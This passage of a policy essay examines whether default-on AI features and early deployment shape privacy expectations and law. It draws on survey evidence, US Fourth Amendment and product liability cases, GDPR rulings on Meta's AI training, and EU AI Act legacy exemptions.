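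| When surveyed | People | Expected privacy of phone contents (1 to 5) | Phone searches thought to need a warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the ruling | 700 | 2.79 | 66% |
| One week after | 751 | 3.00 | 72% |
| One year after | 1,399 | 2.74 | 66% |
| Two years after | 1,294 | 2.78 | 65% |

Expected privacy rose slightly in the week after the ruling, but the increase disappeared within a year. It came entirely from the 40% who said they had heard of the ruling. They thought 77% of the phone searches needed a warrant. Those who had not heard of it thought 68% did, much the same as people surveyed before the ruling. Expectations about physical searches, such as opening a backpack, did not change significantly. Neither did expectations about tracking a car by GPS, though legal scholars thought the ruling had broad implications for electronic surveillance.

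At the end of the later surveys, the researchers told everyone what the court had decided and asked the phone questions again. Among people who had not known about the ruling, the expectation score rose from 2.83 to 3.67, four times the rise that the actual news had produced. Kugler and Strahilevitz had expected this because they suspected that people would repeat what the survey had just told them. Experiments on existence bias may likewise produce a much bigger effect than ordinary life does, because they often tell people that something is established or widespread and then immediately ask for an opinion.

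### Hearing about a rule and living with a product

The study is a good test of whether news of a legal change alters expectations, but a much weaker test of how years of daily use might alter them. Most Americans have never been arrested, so most respondents were answering questions about a situation they knew from television. They also had no reason to think about the ruling again after the week it made headlines. By contrast, people with an AI assistant in their messaging app see it every time they look for a contact.

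The ruling also expanded privacy, and Kugler and Strahilevitz acknowledge that people might react differently to one that reduced it, although their best guess is that the reaction would be similar. They cannot rule out that people eventually notice changes in police practice and come to see them as normal. They doubt this matters much, because the public rarely sees police searches and so has no opportunity to get used to them. They cite an older survey in which people still considered police use of informants and bank records highly intrusive, even though courts had allowed both for many years. By this argument, people could get used to an assistant that appears on the screen every day, but not to a hidden permission to train AI on their data.

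The surveys also contain some evidence that expectations of privacy slowly decline. The researchers asked whether other kinds of surveillance would violate people's reasonable expectations of privacy. For police switching on the webcam of a suspect's laptop, the average answer fell from 4.03 out of 5 before the ruling to 3.75 two years later. That drop is larger than the rise the ruling caused, and it showed no sign of reversing. Answers also fell for facial recognition at the Super Bowl, from 2.67 to 2.47, and for getting emails from an internet provider.

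Kugler and Strahilevitz point out that these declines went the opposite way from the ruling, so the ruling can't have caused them. One possible cause is growing familiarity with surveillance. Another is the early 2016 dispute over a San Bernardino gunman's locked iPhone, which may have made people more sympathetic to the police. Expectations about several other practices, including park cameras and phone location records, did not change significantly. The declines are therefore only weak evidence that expectations erode. To find out whether use changes people's minds, researchers would need to follow the same people over years, as some have done with Facebook users.

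### Use, resignation and approval

AI offers a rough test, because use has grown quickly while pollsters have kept asking people what they think. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that about a quarter used them daily. Pew changed the wording between the surveys, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. The direction is clear, though, because the share who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025 under consistent wording.

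Opinions of AI remained negative. In the 2026 survey, 40% expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one. Some 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Most respondents (71%) believed it would make their personal information less secure.

Pew asked two questions in both 2024 and 2026 that help show whether views are softening. The share of people with little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% both times. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%. If chatbot use really did grow by 16 percentage points, and a third of the new users gained confidence in the companies as a result, the 59% would have fallen to about 54%, unless something else made other people more distrustful.

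Distrust of the companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats, leaving the total unchanged. A Republican administration took office between the surveys, and party loyalty probably explains more of this pattern than experience with chatbots does. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell whether Americans would have become more distrustful if they had used AI less.

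The differences between age groups also fit poorly with the idea that use leads to approval. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT. Yet 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those 50 and over. Younger people may have other reasons for pessimism, such as worries about finding work, but wider use has not made their age group optimistic.

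People can also like a tool and dislike its effects on the world. In the Pew survey, 30% of all adults, or about six in ten chatbot users, said that chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% of all adults said that chatbots hurt it. Users' satisfaction with a chatbot does not imply consent to the way companies release AI or collect data.

People might also go on using what they object to out of resignation. The communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow use the term digital resignation for the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this feeling, for instance by making their data practices hard to understand. Resigned users look like contented ones in a company's usage figures. They have adjusted their predictions but, unlike Laurin's participants, have not come to like the situation.

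Resignation could explain why use is rising while many people fear for their personal data. So could a deliberate trade-off, in which people dislike the risk but think the help is worth it. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking people whether they want more control and whether they believe they could get it. They could also offer an easy way to refuse the data collection while keeping the tool. People who approve of the collection would ignore the offer, and resigned people would accept it. People making a trade-off would accept it too, but would refuse an offer that required giving up the tool.

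The Pew figures on chatbots mostly reflect use of ChatGPT, which people have to seek out. Far more Americans use it (44%) than Meta AI (14%), even though Meta has put its assistant inside apps that people already had. AI summaries at the top of search results are closer to a true default, and 60% of adults say they read them. Another 10% are not sure whether they do, and it is hard to see how they could have approved of the summaries.

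People who are resigned to a default seldom protest, so a legislature that waits for public anger may wait a long time and mistake the silence for consent. But unlike people who approve of the default, they have little reason to defend it if a legislature decides to end it. If Laurin is right, the new rule would also start gaining popularity within days of taking effect.

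## How do public expectations enter legal tests?

American law on police searches, product liability law and European data protection law all have tests that depend on expectations. The wording usually leaves room for both a predictive reading, about what will happen, and a normative one, about what should happen. Whether the law still protects people who are resigned to a practice depends on which reading judges use. A company can weaken their protection under the predictive reading just by making its practice familiar, but familiarity should matter much less under the normative one.

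### Police searches

The "reasonable expectation of privacy" that Kugler and Strahilevitz studied comes from Katz v. United States (1967), a case about the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. FBI agents had recorded a gambler's calls with a device on the outside of a public phone booth. The Supreme Court held that this was a search even though nobody had entered the booth. In a separate opinion, Justice John Marshall Harlan set out the test that courts have used since. It requires that the person actually expected privacy and that society is prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable.

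"Reasonable" could mean "likely to be right" or "worthy of protection". In California v. Ciraolo (1986), the Court leaned towards the first meaning. Police had flown over a man's back garden and seen marijuana plants. The Court held that this was not a search, partly because private and commercial flights had become routine. The man had put up a ten-foot fence, so he wanted privacy, but the growth of aviation had made his expectation of it unreasonable.

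Kyllo v. United States (2001) ties legal protection to how widely a technology is used. Federal agents had pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's house from the street and found hot areas that suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was a search. Under Justice Antonin Scalia's rule, police conduct a search when they use technology to learn details of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going inside, at least if the technology is "not in general public use".

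Justice John Paul Stevens objected that this condition protects people's privacy less as more people own the device, even though the threat to privacy grows. He added that manufacturers had already made thousands of thermal imagers and that anyone could rent one by phone. The majority hardly defended the condition. Scalia replied that it came from earlier cases such as Ciraolo and that the Court did not need to re-examine it, because thermal imaging was plainly not routine. Since 2014, shops have sold thermal cameras that plug into a phone and cost a few hundred dollars.

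Kyllo matters to the lock-in hypothesis because it could let a default setting weaken legal protection without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose phone makers shipped an AI feature, switched on by default, that could work out what people were saying indoors from tiny vibrations in a window. Even if everyone hated it, police could argue that the technology was in general public use. But Scalia also wrote that his rule preserved the degree of privacy people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted in 1791. A court that held to this fixed baseline would not consider how many phones had the feature.

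### Closure and nonintervention

In *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* (2021), the law professors Matthew Tokson and Ari Waldman describe two principles that courts follow when they rely on social norms. Under the closure principle, judges assume that norms can settle and apply the ones they think have settled. Under the nonintervention principle, they avoid ruling on a new surveillance practice until the norms around it become clear.

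City of Ontario v. Quon (2010) is an example of judicial nonintervention. A California city had read the text messages on a police officer's work pager, and the Supreme Court upheld the search without deciding whether the officer had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The Court warned against saying too much about a new technology "before its role in society has become clear".

Tokson and Waldman object that norms don't settle by themselves while judges wait. Companies that profit from data design their products to encourage sharing, and police can use the new tools in the meantime. When a court later looks for a settled norm, it may find one that the companies made. The two principles can work together, because waiting gives companies time to shape a norm and relying on settled norms gives it legal force. Surveillance creep makes this easier. Once a city has traffic cameras, adding facial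 recognition looks like a small extension, and judges have often treated new surveillance as harmless because it used existing equipment.

The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that judges should wait until a technology, its uses and its effects on society have stabilised. The history of wiretapping partly supports him, since early intervention can lock in a lax rule as well as a strict one. In 1928 the Supreme Court ruled in Olmstead v. United States that tapping phone lines was not a search, and that ruling stood until Katz, 39 years later. But if courts wait until everyone has the product, Kyllo suggests that the delay will usually favour the seller.

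Tokson and Waldman's criticism applies to norms that judges infer from common practice. They exclude public attitudes measured by surveys, which they think are unlikely to cause the same problems. This is plausible because people's stated expectations of privacy have changed much less than technology has. Surveys would therefore give judges a more stable baseline than looking only at what people tolerate.

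### Nicks and chops

Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, in *Privacy Nicks* (2023), explain how privacy expectations could fall without any single change that a court would stop. A "nick" is a use of technology that exposes people a little more but carries little immediate risk of harm, such as a camera in a doorbell or in a pair of glasses. A "chop" carries a significant and immediate risk. Lawmakers target chops and ignore nicks, so each nick can start the normalization cycle that Hartzog describes again.

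Hartzog and colleagues give three reasons why privacy law misses small intrusions, which they call "nicks". Courts usually want proof of harm, and people finding a feature creepy isn't enough. The law also readily treats people as having waived their privacy, especially over small matters. And judges look for close, direct consequences for the person complaining, which leaves out effects that build up over years or fall on somebody else. An AI assistant in a search bar would escape legal attention for all three reasons.

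Kerr again takes the opposing view, arguing that courts respond to new technology by raising or lowering protection until they have roughly restored the old balance between police and public. He calls this equilibrium adjustment. The Supreme Court's rulings on phone searches and location records fit this theory well. Hartzog and colleagues reply that surveillance has kept growing even as privacy rules have become stronger.

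That reply only partly answers Kerr. Courts may be restoring the balance for police searches while companies collect more data, because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. Growth in surveillance is also not evidence that falling expectations caused it, since weak enforcement or well-funded lobbying would produce the same trend. Hartzog and colleagues doubt that better versions of "reasonable expectations" will help, and prefer bans, rules on how companies design products, and protection for groups as well as individuals.

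### Dangerous products

Product liability law decides when a company must pay for harm caused by a defective product. In many American states, one way to prove a defect is the consumer expectations test. Under a 1965 version in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a product is defective only if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, given what the community commonly knows. Good whiskey, for example, is not defective merely because it makes some people drunk.

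Widespread use of a flawed product can therefore protect its seller, because the more familiar people are with a flaw, the harder it may be to call it a defect. If everybody knows that chatbots make things up, the ordinary consumer arguably expects it. A company can reinforce that expectation by printing a warning under every answer.

In Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), California's supreme court held that a product that meets consumers' expectations can still be defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Meeting expectations isn't enough because consumers often don't know how safe a product could have been. In Soule v. General Motors (1994), the same court limited the expectations test to cases where people know from ordinary experience how safely the product should perform. Most disputes about how a language model works probably wouldn't meet that condition, so experts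 would have to argue about risks and benefits instead.

The European Union also uses an expectations test, with different wording. Directive 2024/2853 covers products, now expressly including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The directive's explanatory text calls for an objective analysis of what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the injured person hoped or feared. If the manufacturer still controls a product after selling it, for example through updates, courts also consider expectations after the date of sale.

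The previous directive, from 1985, had nearly the same phrase, and judges interpreted it as a fairly demanding standard. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that every pacemaker in a series could count as defective if the series had an abnormal risk of failure, because patients who depend on such devices are entitled to expect especially high safety. In A v. National Blood Authority (2001), the English judge Michael Burton ruled for patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the infection, but Burton held that the public had not accepted that risk and was entitled to expect clean blood.

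Burton allowed for risks that the public knows about and accepts. In principle, this matches the distinction between approval and resignation, but a court would need some way to tell them apart. The directive also covers only certain kinds of loss, such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so someone who only resents an assistant she can't remove has no claim under it.

### Personal data

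The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to have a legal ground for using personal data. One ground is consent, and another is legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without consent if its interest is genuine, it needs the data to pursue that interest, and people's own interests and rights don't outweigh it. When a setting that allows AI training on user data is on by default, the company almost always relies on legitimate interest, because leaving a setting untouched is not valid consent.

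A regulator or court considers people's expectations when it weighs the two sides. Under recital 47, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the regulation, it matters whether people could reasonably expect the use "at the time and in the context of the collection" of their data. Someone who posted holiday photographs in 2012 could hardly have expected them to be used to train a language model, and later publicity doesn't change that. Habituation can still affect what that person could reasonably expect for anything they post from now on.

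In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted an opinion accepting that legitimate interest can justify training AI models. The board listed factors that affect whether people can reasonably expect such training, including whether their data was public, how they were related to the company, and whether they knew their data was online. It added that mentioning AI training in a privacy policy does not by itself mean people can reasonably expect it. Its draft guidelines from two months earlier had also distinguished reasonable expectations from common industry practice. If courts follow the guidelines, a company can't defend AI training by pointing out that its competitors all do it.

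### Meta in Cologne

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied this test on 23 May 2025. Meta had announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on what adults in Europe posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked for an urgent order to stop the training. Because the case was urgent, the judges reviewed the evidence only in summary form.

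According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the court found that Meta had a real and clearly stated interest in offering a conversational assistant. It then found the data necessary, accepting Meta's argument that anonymised data, or data only from people's conversations with the AI, would produce an inferior product. The court still had to weigh Meta's interest against its users' rights.

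The court found that anyone who posted publicly after 26 June 2024 could reasonably expect Meta to use their posts for training, because Meta had announced on 10 June that training would begin on that date. In the urgent proceedings, the court could not establish the same expectation for older posts, but it allowed Meta to use them because users could object or make their posts private. People who appeared in other users' posts often could do neither. The court allowed Meta to use their data as well because it judged the intrusion to be slight.

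Expectations therefore supported training on the newer posts but didn't decide the case, because the court reached the same result for the older posts without them. The chance to object can't have been essential either, because the court allowed training on third parties' data without it. The judges allowed the training for every group because they thought the harm small and Meta's interest very weighty. They considered the harm small because the posts were already public and Meta had removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers. To show the weight of Meta's interest, they cited the EU's AI Act, which aims to make Europe a leader in trustworthy AI. They thought a ban on the training would undermine that aim.

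The June 2024 date is also odd because after regulators objected, Meta told users that it was postponing the training and would give them more information before it began. Someone who posted in the autumn of 2024 had last heard that the plan was on hold. The court in effect treated an announcement as an expectation, which makes it very easy for a company to create expectations without millions of people using a feature.

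The law firm Taylor Wessing draws two practical lessons from the judgment. The first is that a line in a privacy policy may not be enough to create an expectation, because people seldom notice it. The second is the court's suggestion that people are more likely to expect training that improves the product they gave the data to. This could reward companies for adding AI to all their products, because once an assistant is part of a messaging app, training the assistant looks like improving the app.

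heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, called the decision "unbelievable". The court had also allowed Meta to train on sensitive information, such as health or religion, that users had posted publicly about themselves. It was less sure about sensitive information concerning other people, and said it would refer that question to the EU's Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial.

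*AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) gives the most detailed criticism. Pesch, a law professor, spoke to two people who had attended the six-hour hearing, one of them on the consumer organisation's side. They said the judges later reversed the view given at the hearing. They also said a Meta manager's statements, which the court treated as formal affirmations, did not meet the legal requirements for them. Pesch also objects to the weight the court gave to a one-page press release, containing no legal reasoning, that the Irish regulator had issued the night before. The objection form was so hard to find that newspapers and content creators published instructions. Even so, Pesch grants that Meta gave its users more say than its rivals did.

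Hamburg's data protection commissioner had told the court that he would start urgent proceedings, but he dropped the plan after the Cologne judgment for the sake of a consistent European position. On 12 August 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein dismissed a Dutch foundation's application to stop the training, which had been going on for 11 weeks. It held that the matter was not urgent enough and did not decide the question of expectations. The Cologne judgment is final, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025), but as a ruling on an urgent application it does not settle the law for a full trial.

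### "Entitled" and "reasonable"

A lawyer who wants to keep habituation out of these tests can argue that "entitled" and "reasonable" are normative words. Smith v. Maryland (1979) is good authority for this. In that case, the US Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on television that it would start entering homes without warrants. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, but the Court said that expectations conditioned in this way could not decide how much protection they had. A court would instead have to ask how much privacy people should be able to expect.

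The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in July 2023 that Facebook's users cannot reasonably expect the company to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent, even though the service is free. Facebook had by then been showing personalised advertising for well over a decade, and surely most users knew it. The judgment therefore makes sense only if "reasonably expect" means more than "predict". It is the clearest example of a widespread practice not becoming the legal baseline, and it is hard to reconcile with the Cologne decision, where a single announcement was enough.

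However, judges don't apply the normative reading consistently. In Smith, the Court held that callers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dialled, because they knew that the phone company recorded them. The Court relied on what callers would predict rather than what they were entitled to, although the same opinion warned against doing so.

Common practice may also influence legal tests through the word "reasonable". The legal scholar Kevin Tobia found in 2018 that people's idea of a reasonable amount tends to fall between the average and the ideal, much as Bear and Knobe found for "normal". If judges and jurors think this way too, a practice will seem somewhat more reasonable to them as it spreads, even when they are trying to decide what people deserve.

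A normative test also depends on which values the court applies, and these won't always favour users. The Cologne judges looked beyond what users had come to expect, to Europe's ambition to lead in AI. Reading "reasonable" normatively protects people against the effects of habituation, but it also makes their protection depend on the legislature's current goals.

### Article 88c

In November 2025, about six months after Meta began training AI on European posts, the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR. The article would have stated expressly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. It was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, whose amendments to the AI Act passed separately. For a few months in 2026, European legislators seemed to be refusing to write this established practice into law.

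In their compromise text of 15 April, the member states' governments opposed the article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* (2026). They went further than the EU's own data protection bodies, which, Agence Europe noted, had favoured the article if it came with safeguards. The governments opposed it when AI was already widely deployed, which counts against the idea that mass deployment determines the rules.

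The rejection was only partial. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) found that by May much of the article's language had moved into a recital, which can guide interpretation but is not binding. The governments had also dropped the unconditional right to object that the Commission had offered users in return. Barczentewicz, who wanted the article adopted, concluded that this left the ordinary balancing test in place. Meta had already won in Cologne under that test, so rejecting the article would not have stopped the training.

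In September, business groups wrote in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that their priority was the return of a clear legal basis for AI training. On 21 October, the governments changed their minds and agreed a negotiating position in the Council of the EU that includes the clause as Article 88 bis. The clause would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent.

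Sources disagree about how much this would change. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that AI companies already rely on legitimate interest and that the clause would settle a legal argument in their favour. The balancing of interests and the right to object would remain. *AI* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, describes the clause as a general permission under which companies' profits would typically override people's rights, including for data from decades ago. Cornelißen's reading seems closer to the clause as both sources describe it, because the clause refers back to a ground that requires balancing. But noyb has reason to worry about how regulators would strike that balance once the legislature had singled out AI as a legitimate purpose.

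Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Germany was hardly defending privacy with its vote, since it had pressed hardest for further changes and wanted to exempt some companies from the GDPR altogether (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Estonia, Bulgaria and Latvia had objected that the regulation should not single out one technology. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data, and to anonymise it.

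The return of the clause fits the lock-in hypothesis better than the April text did, because it would confirm what companies were already doing. It gives little support to the version in which lock-in works through public opinion, because users' expectations played no visible part in the debate. The governments and companies argued about competitiveness, legal certainty and whether the law should stay neutral between technologies. The Commission might well have proposed the same clause even if Meta had waited for permission, since European AI companies would have wanted it too.

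The clause is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and its two lead negotiators disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, told a consumer group's event that she would accept no compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, a conservative, wants "a real deregulation agenda". They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through before talks with the Council can begin. Until those talks produce a law, a court hearing a case like the one in Cologne must still apply the existing balancing test. Someone who posted before June 2024 can therefore still argue that she had no reason to expect her posts to be used to train AI.

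## When do rules take existing products as their starting point?

A product can shape later rules without changing anyone's opinion of it. Legislators may exempt products that companies have already sold, and officials may count the loss of a feature against a proposed rule. A company may recruit its customers to campaign against a ban, or argue that its new AI model is hardly more dangerous than models people can already use.

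### Article 111

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, and Annex III lists these uses, such as screening job applicants. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products the EU already regulates, which Annex I covers, such as medical devices and toys. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep logs, control data quality and allow for human oversight.

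Under Article 111(2) of the Act, the high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market before a cut-off date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Without such a change, the exemption never expires, except for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026 for every high-risk system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), adopted in June 2026 and published in July, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also replaced the fixed cut-off in Article 111 with a cross-reference to "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113".

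Article 113 sets several application dates for Chapter III. The section on the bodies that certify products has applied since August 2025, some other parts have applied since August 2026, and the core sections will apply from December 2027 or August 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* takes the last two dates as the cut-offs. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* similarly refers to "the corresponding date of application", and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III. But in late August 2026, a month after the amendments took effect, the European Commission was still telling companies that the cut-off was 2 August 2026.

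The choice of date determines whether a hiring tool first sold in September 2026 ever has to comply. Under the Commission's version, it must comply from December 2027, while the law firms' version exempts it for as long as its design stays the same. The law firms are probably right, because the duties an old system would need to be exempted from are in the core sections. Recital 39 of the amending regulation also describes the exempt systems as those on the market "before the relevant provisions" apply.

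The amendments delayed the duties for Annex I systems by one year. On this reading, they also moved the cut-off for the exemption by two years, from August 2026 to August 2028, which helps these systems more than the delay alone would.

Recital 39 also widens the exemption. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the cut-off can keep selling units of the same type and model afterwards without certification, as long as the design doesn't change. This is more generous than usual. The Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, treats each item as reaching the market separately, so a new rule normally covers items sold after it takes effect, even if the model is old. Under recital 39, one sale of a hiring tool to one employer in November 2027 could exempt sales of the same tool to thousands of employers in the 2030s.

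The other legacy clauses in Article 111 all have an end date. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces them from the official consolidated text.

| Already on the market | Cut-off date | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk by use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
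| High-risk and intended for public authorities | As above | Comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Parts of the EU's large shared databases | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output by 2 December 2026 |

The last row matters most for default-on consumer features. An assistant in a messaging app isn't usually high-risk, so it doesn't need the open-ended exemption, but it does generate text, which its provider must mark. *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (Van Eecke and Eastwood, 2025) reported that the Commission had proposed giving existing generators until 2 February 2027 to comply. Legislators shortened this to 2 December 2026, only four months after the duty began for new systems, even though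 hundreds of millions of people were already using existing ones.

The Act's prohibitions, including the new ban on AI sexual images made without consent, have no legacy clause and apply to every system regardless of when it was launched. So the EU is willing to make companies withdraw existing products when it considers a practice bad enough.

### Loophole or fair warning?

Soares (2026) collected the main criticisms in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* while the amendments were still under negotiation. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole" and warned that it would reward companies for launching early. This incentive is greatest for the riskiest systems because they carry the most duties. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, pointed out that a hiring system launched before December 2027 could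 stay outside the Act indefinitely.

*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other campaign groups, makes the same complaint about incentives. The EDPB and EDPS, the EU's two data protection bodies, also noted in January 2026 that a later cut-off would let more systems count as "legacy". In June 2021, they had already objected to exempting existing systems.

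It is too early to know whether companies are rushing to launch, but American air pollution law shows how an open-ended exemption can backfire. From 1970, the Clean Air Act imposed strict federal standards on new power plants and largely spared existing ones unless their owners modified them. Legislators expected the old plants to close eventually. But exempting old equipment gives owners a reason to keep it running, as the economist Robert Stavins argued in a 2006 review of such rules. In 1999 the US government sued several utilities that had made large upgrades to old coal plants and called the work routine maintenance.

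AI providers may have a similar argument about what counts as a "significant" change. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by whether the provider foresaw the change in its initial conformity assessment. New high-risk systems must pass this assessment, but legacy systems never had one. Replacing the language model inside a hiring tool would presumably count as significant, but a long series of small updates might not.

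However, AI goes out of date much faster than a coal plant. A hiring tool left unchanged since late 2027 might be hard to sell by 2029, and the provider would lose the exemption by improving it. For software that changes every few months, the clause may be more of a delay than a permanent exemption. It is most valuable to providers whose customers don't care about improvements, who may include employers that want a cheap way to reject applicants.

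The main arguments for exempting existing systems are fairness and practicality. A company that obeyed the law when it built a product has some claim to be exempt from later rules. Some of the duties concern how developers built the system, such as how they chose and checked its training data. A provider may no longer have records of this, and its customers could then lose a tool they depend on.

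Companies also couldn't have prepared properly. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that in 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

These are good reasons to give existing systems more time, but weaker reasons to exempt them indefinitely. The missing standards will eventually exist, and the Act already requires systems used by public authorities to comply by 2030. The legal principle against retroactive rules does not require the exemption either, because the EU's Court of Justice has long held that a new rule normally applies at once to the future effects of an existing situation. The GDPR, for example, gave companies two years to bring their existing data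 processing into line, with no permanent exemption for old databases.

Article 111 is consistent with the lock-in hypothesis in that it makes the rules laxer for products that arrive early. But the popularity of generative AI can't explain the clause, which was already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The amending regulation attributes the 2026 delay to missing standards and national authorities that were not ready, while EDRi blames industry pressure. According to figures that Soares reports from two campaign groups, 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. Neither explanation for the delay gives existing users much of a role.

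### What a feature costs to remove

Regulators often have to estimate a rule's costs and benefits against a baseline before adopting it. In the United States, the main guidance is Circular A-4, from the White House's budget office. The Biden administration revised it in 2023, and the Trump administration restored the 2003 version in 2025. The 2003 version defines the baseline as the best assessment of "the way the world would look absent the proposed action", and allows agencies to assume that this will resemble the present. Under the European Commission's 2021 Better Regulation Guidelines, officials should similarly compare each option with a future in which policy does not change.

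Once a company has deployed an AI feature, the feature is part of the baseline against which a regulator measures costs and benefits. The value people would lose then counts as a cost of removing it, and the harm they would avoid counts as a benefit. This change in baseline alone shouldn't affect the decision. If a feature is worth $100 million a year to users and does $110 million of harm, the regulator should reject it whether the analysis shows a $10 million loss from allowing it or a $10 million gain from removing it.

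Early deployment can change the decision because removing a feature has its own costs. Suppose removal would cost another $30 million a year because other firms have built on the feature, staff have learned to use it and the company would have to redesign its product. Removal would then cost $130 million and prevent $110 million of harm, so the regulator should leave the feature in place. In this example, early deployment changes the right decision whenever the harm is between $100 million and $130 million. Outside that range, the regulator should make the same decision whether or not the feature is already in use.

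How officials value the feature can widen the range. They can measure what people would pay to get it or what they would accept to give it up, and Circular A-4 recognises both. People usually ask for more to give something up, partly because of loss aversion. If users would pay $100 million for the feature but want $140 million to give it up, the harm would have to exceed $170 million before removal was worthwhile.

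Usage figures can distort the estimate further. In the earlier example, 97% of users keep a feature but only 20% would have turned it on. An official who assumes all 97% benefit as much as the keenest users will greatly overstate the cost of a ban. The harms may be much harder to price. Circular A-4 tells agencies to describe important effects that they can't put in dollars, but a loss of privacy described in words easily looks smaller than a large dollar figure.

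A rule requiring opt-in would be much less disruptive than a ban, because people who want the feature could turn it back on. For most buttons and assistants, changing the default therefore adds little disruption, so there should be little lock-in. Changing the rules for training on user data can be more disruptive, because the company may have to retrain or delete a model. Regulators have sometimes required this anyway. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app, delete face recognition models built using its users' photos.

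In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why it can be a mistake to make the best decision each time, taking what exists as given. Their example was a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them with dams, and people build because they know this. A regulator who always counts the cost of removing a deployed feature gives companies the same incentive to deploy features. To avoid this, the regulator would have to announce early that it will disregard costs that companies incur after a certain date, and then disregard them even when they are real.

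Circular A-4 tells agencies to consider more than one baseline when several are reasonable and the choice makes a big difference. When a rule largely restates what a statute already requires, agencies should measure its effects against conditions before the statute. As a partial remedy for treating existing products as the baseline, an agency could likewise publish one analysis that starts from the present and another that starts from the day before the feature launched. The difference between the two would show how much of the case against a rule came from the company launching the feature before the agency regulated it.

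This route matters only where officials do the analysis and act on it. Circular A-4 applies to federal agencies, not to Congress or the courts. EDRi complained that the European Commission had proposed the 2026 amendments without a robust impact assessment.

### Customers as lobbyists

Some companies plan to change the law as part of their business. The law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry named this "regulatory entrepreneurship" in a 2017 article. Such a company starts in a legal grey area, or breaks the rules, and grows quickly in the hope of becoming too popular to ban. It then asks its customers to pressure politicians. Pollman and Barry's leading example is Uber.

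In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit the growth of ride-hailing fleets while the city studied traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed customers long waits or no cars, and invited them to email the mayor and the city council. The city dropped the plan within days. Uber could organise its passengers almost for free because it was already on their phones. People who might have gained from a limit, such as those stuck in traffic, had no one to organise them.

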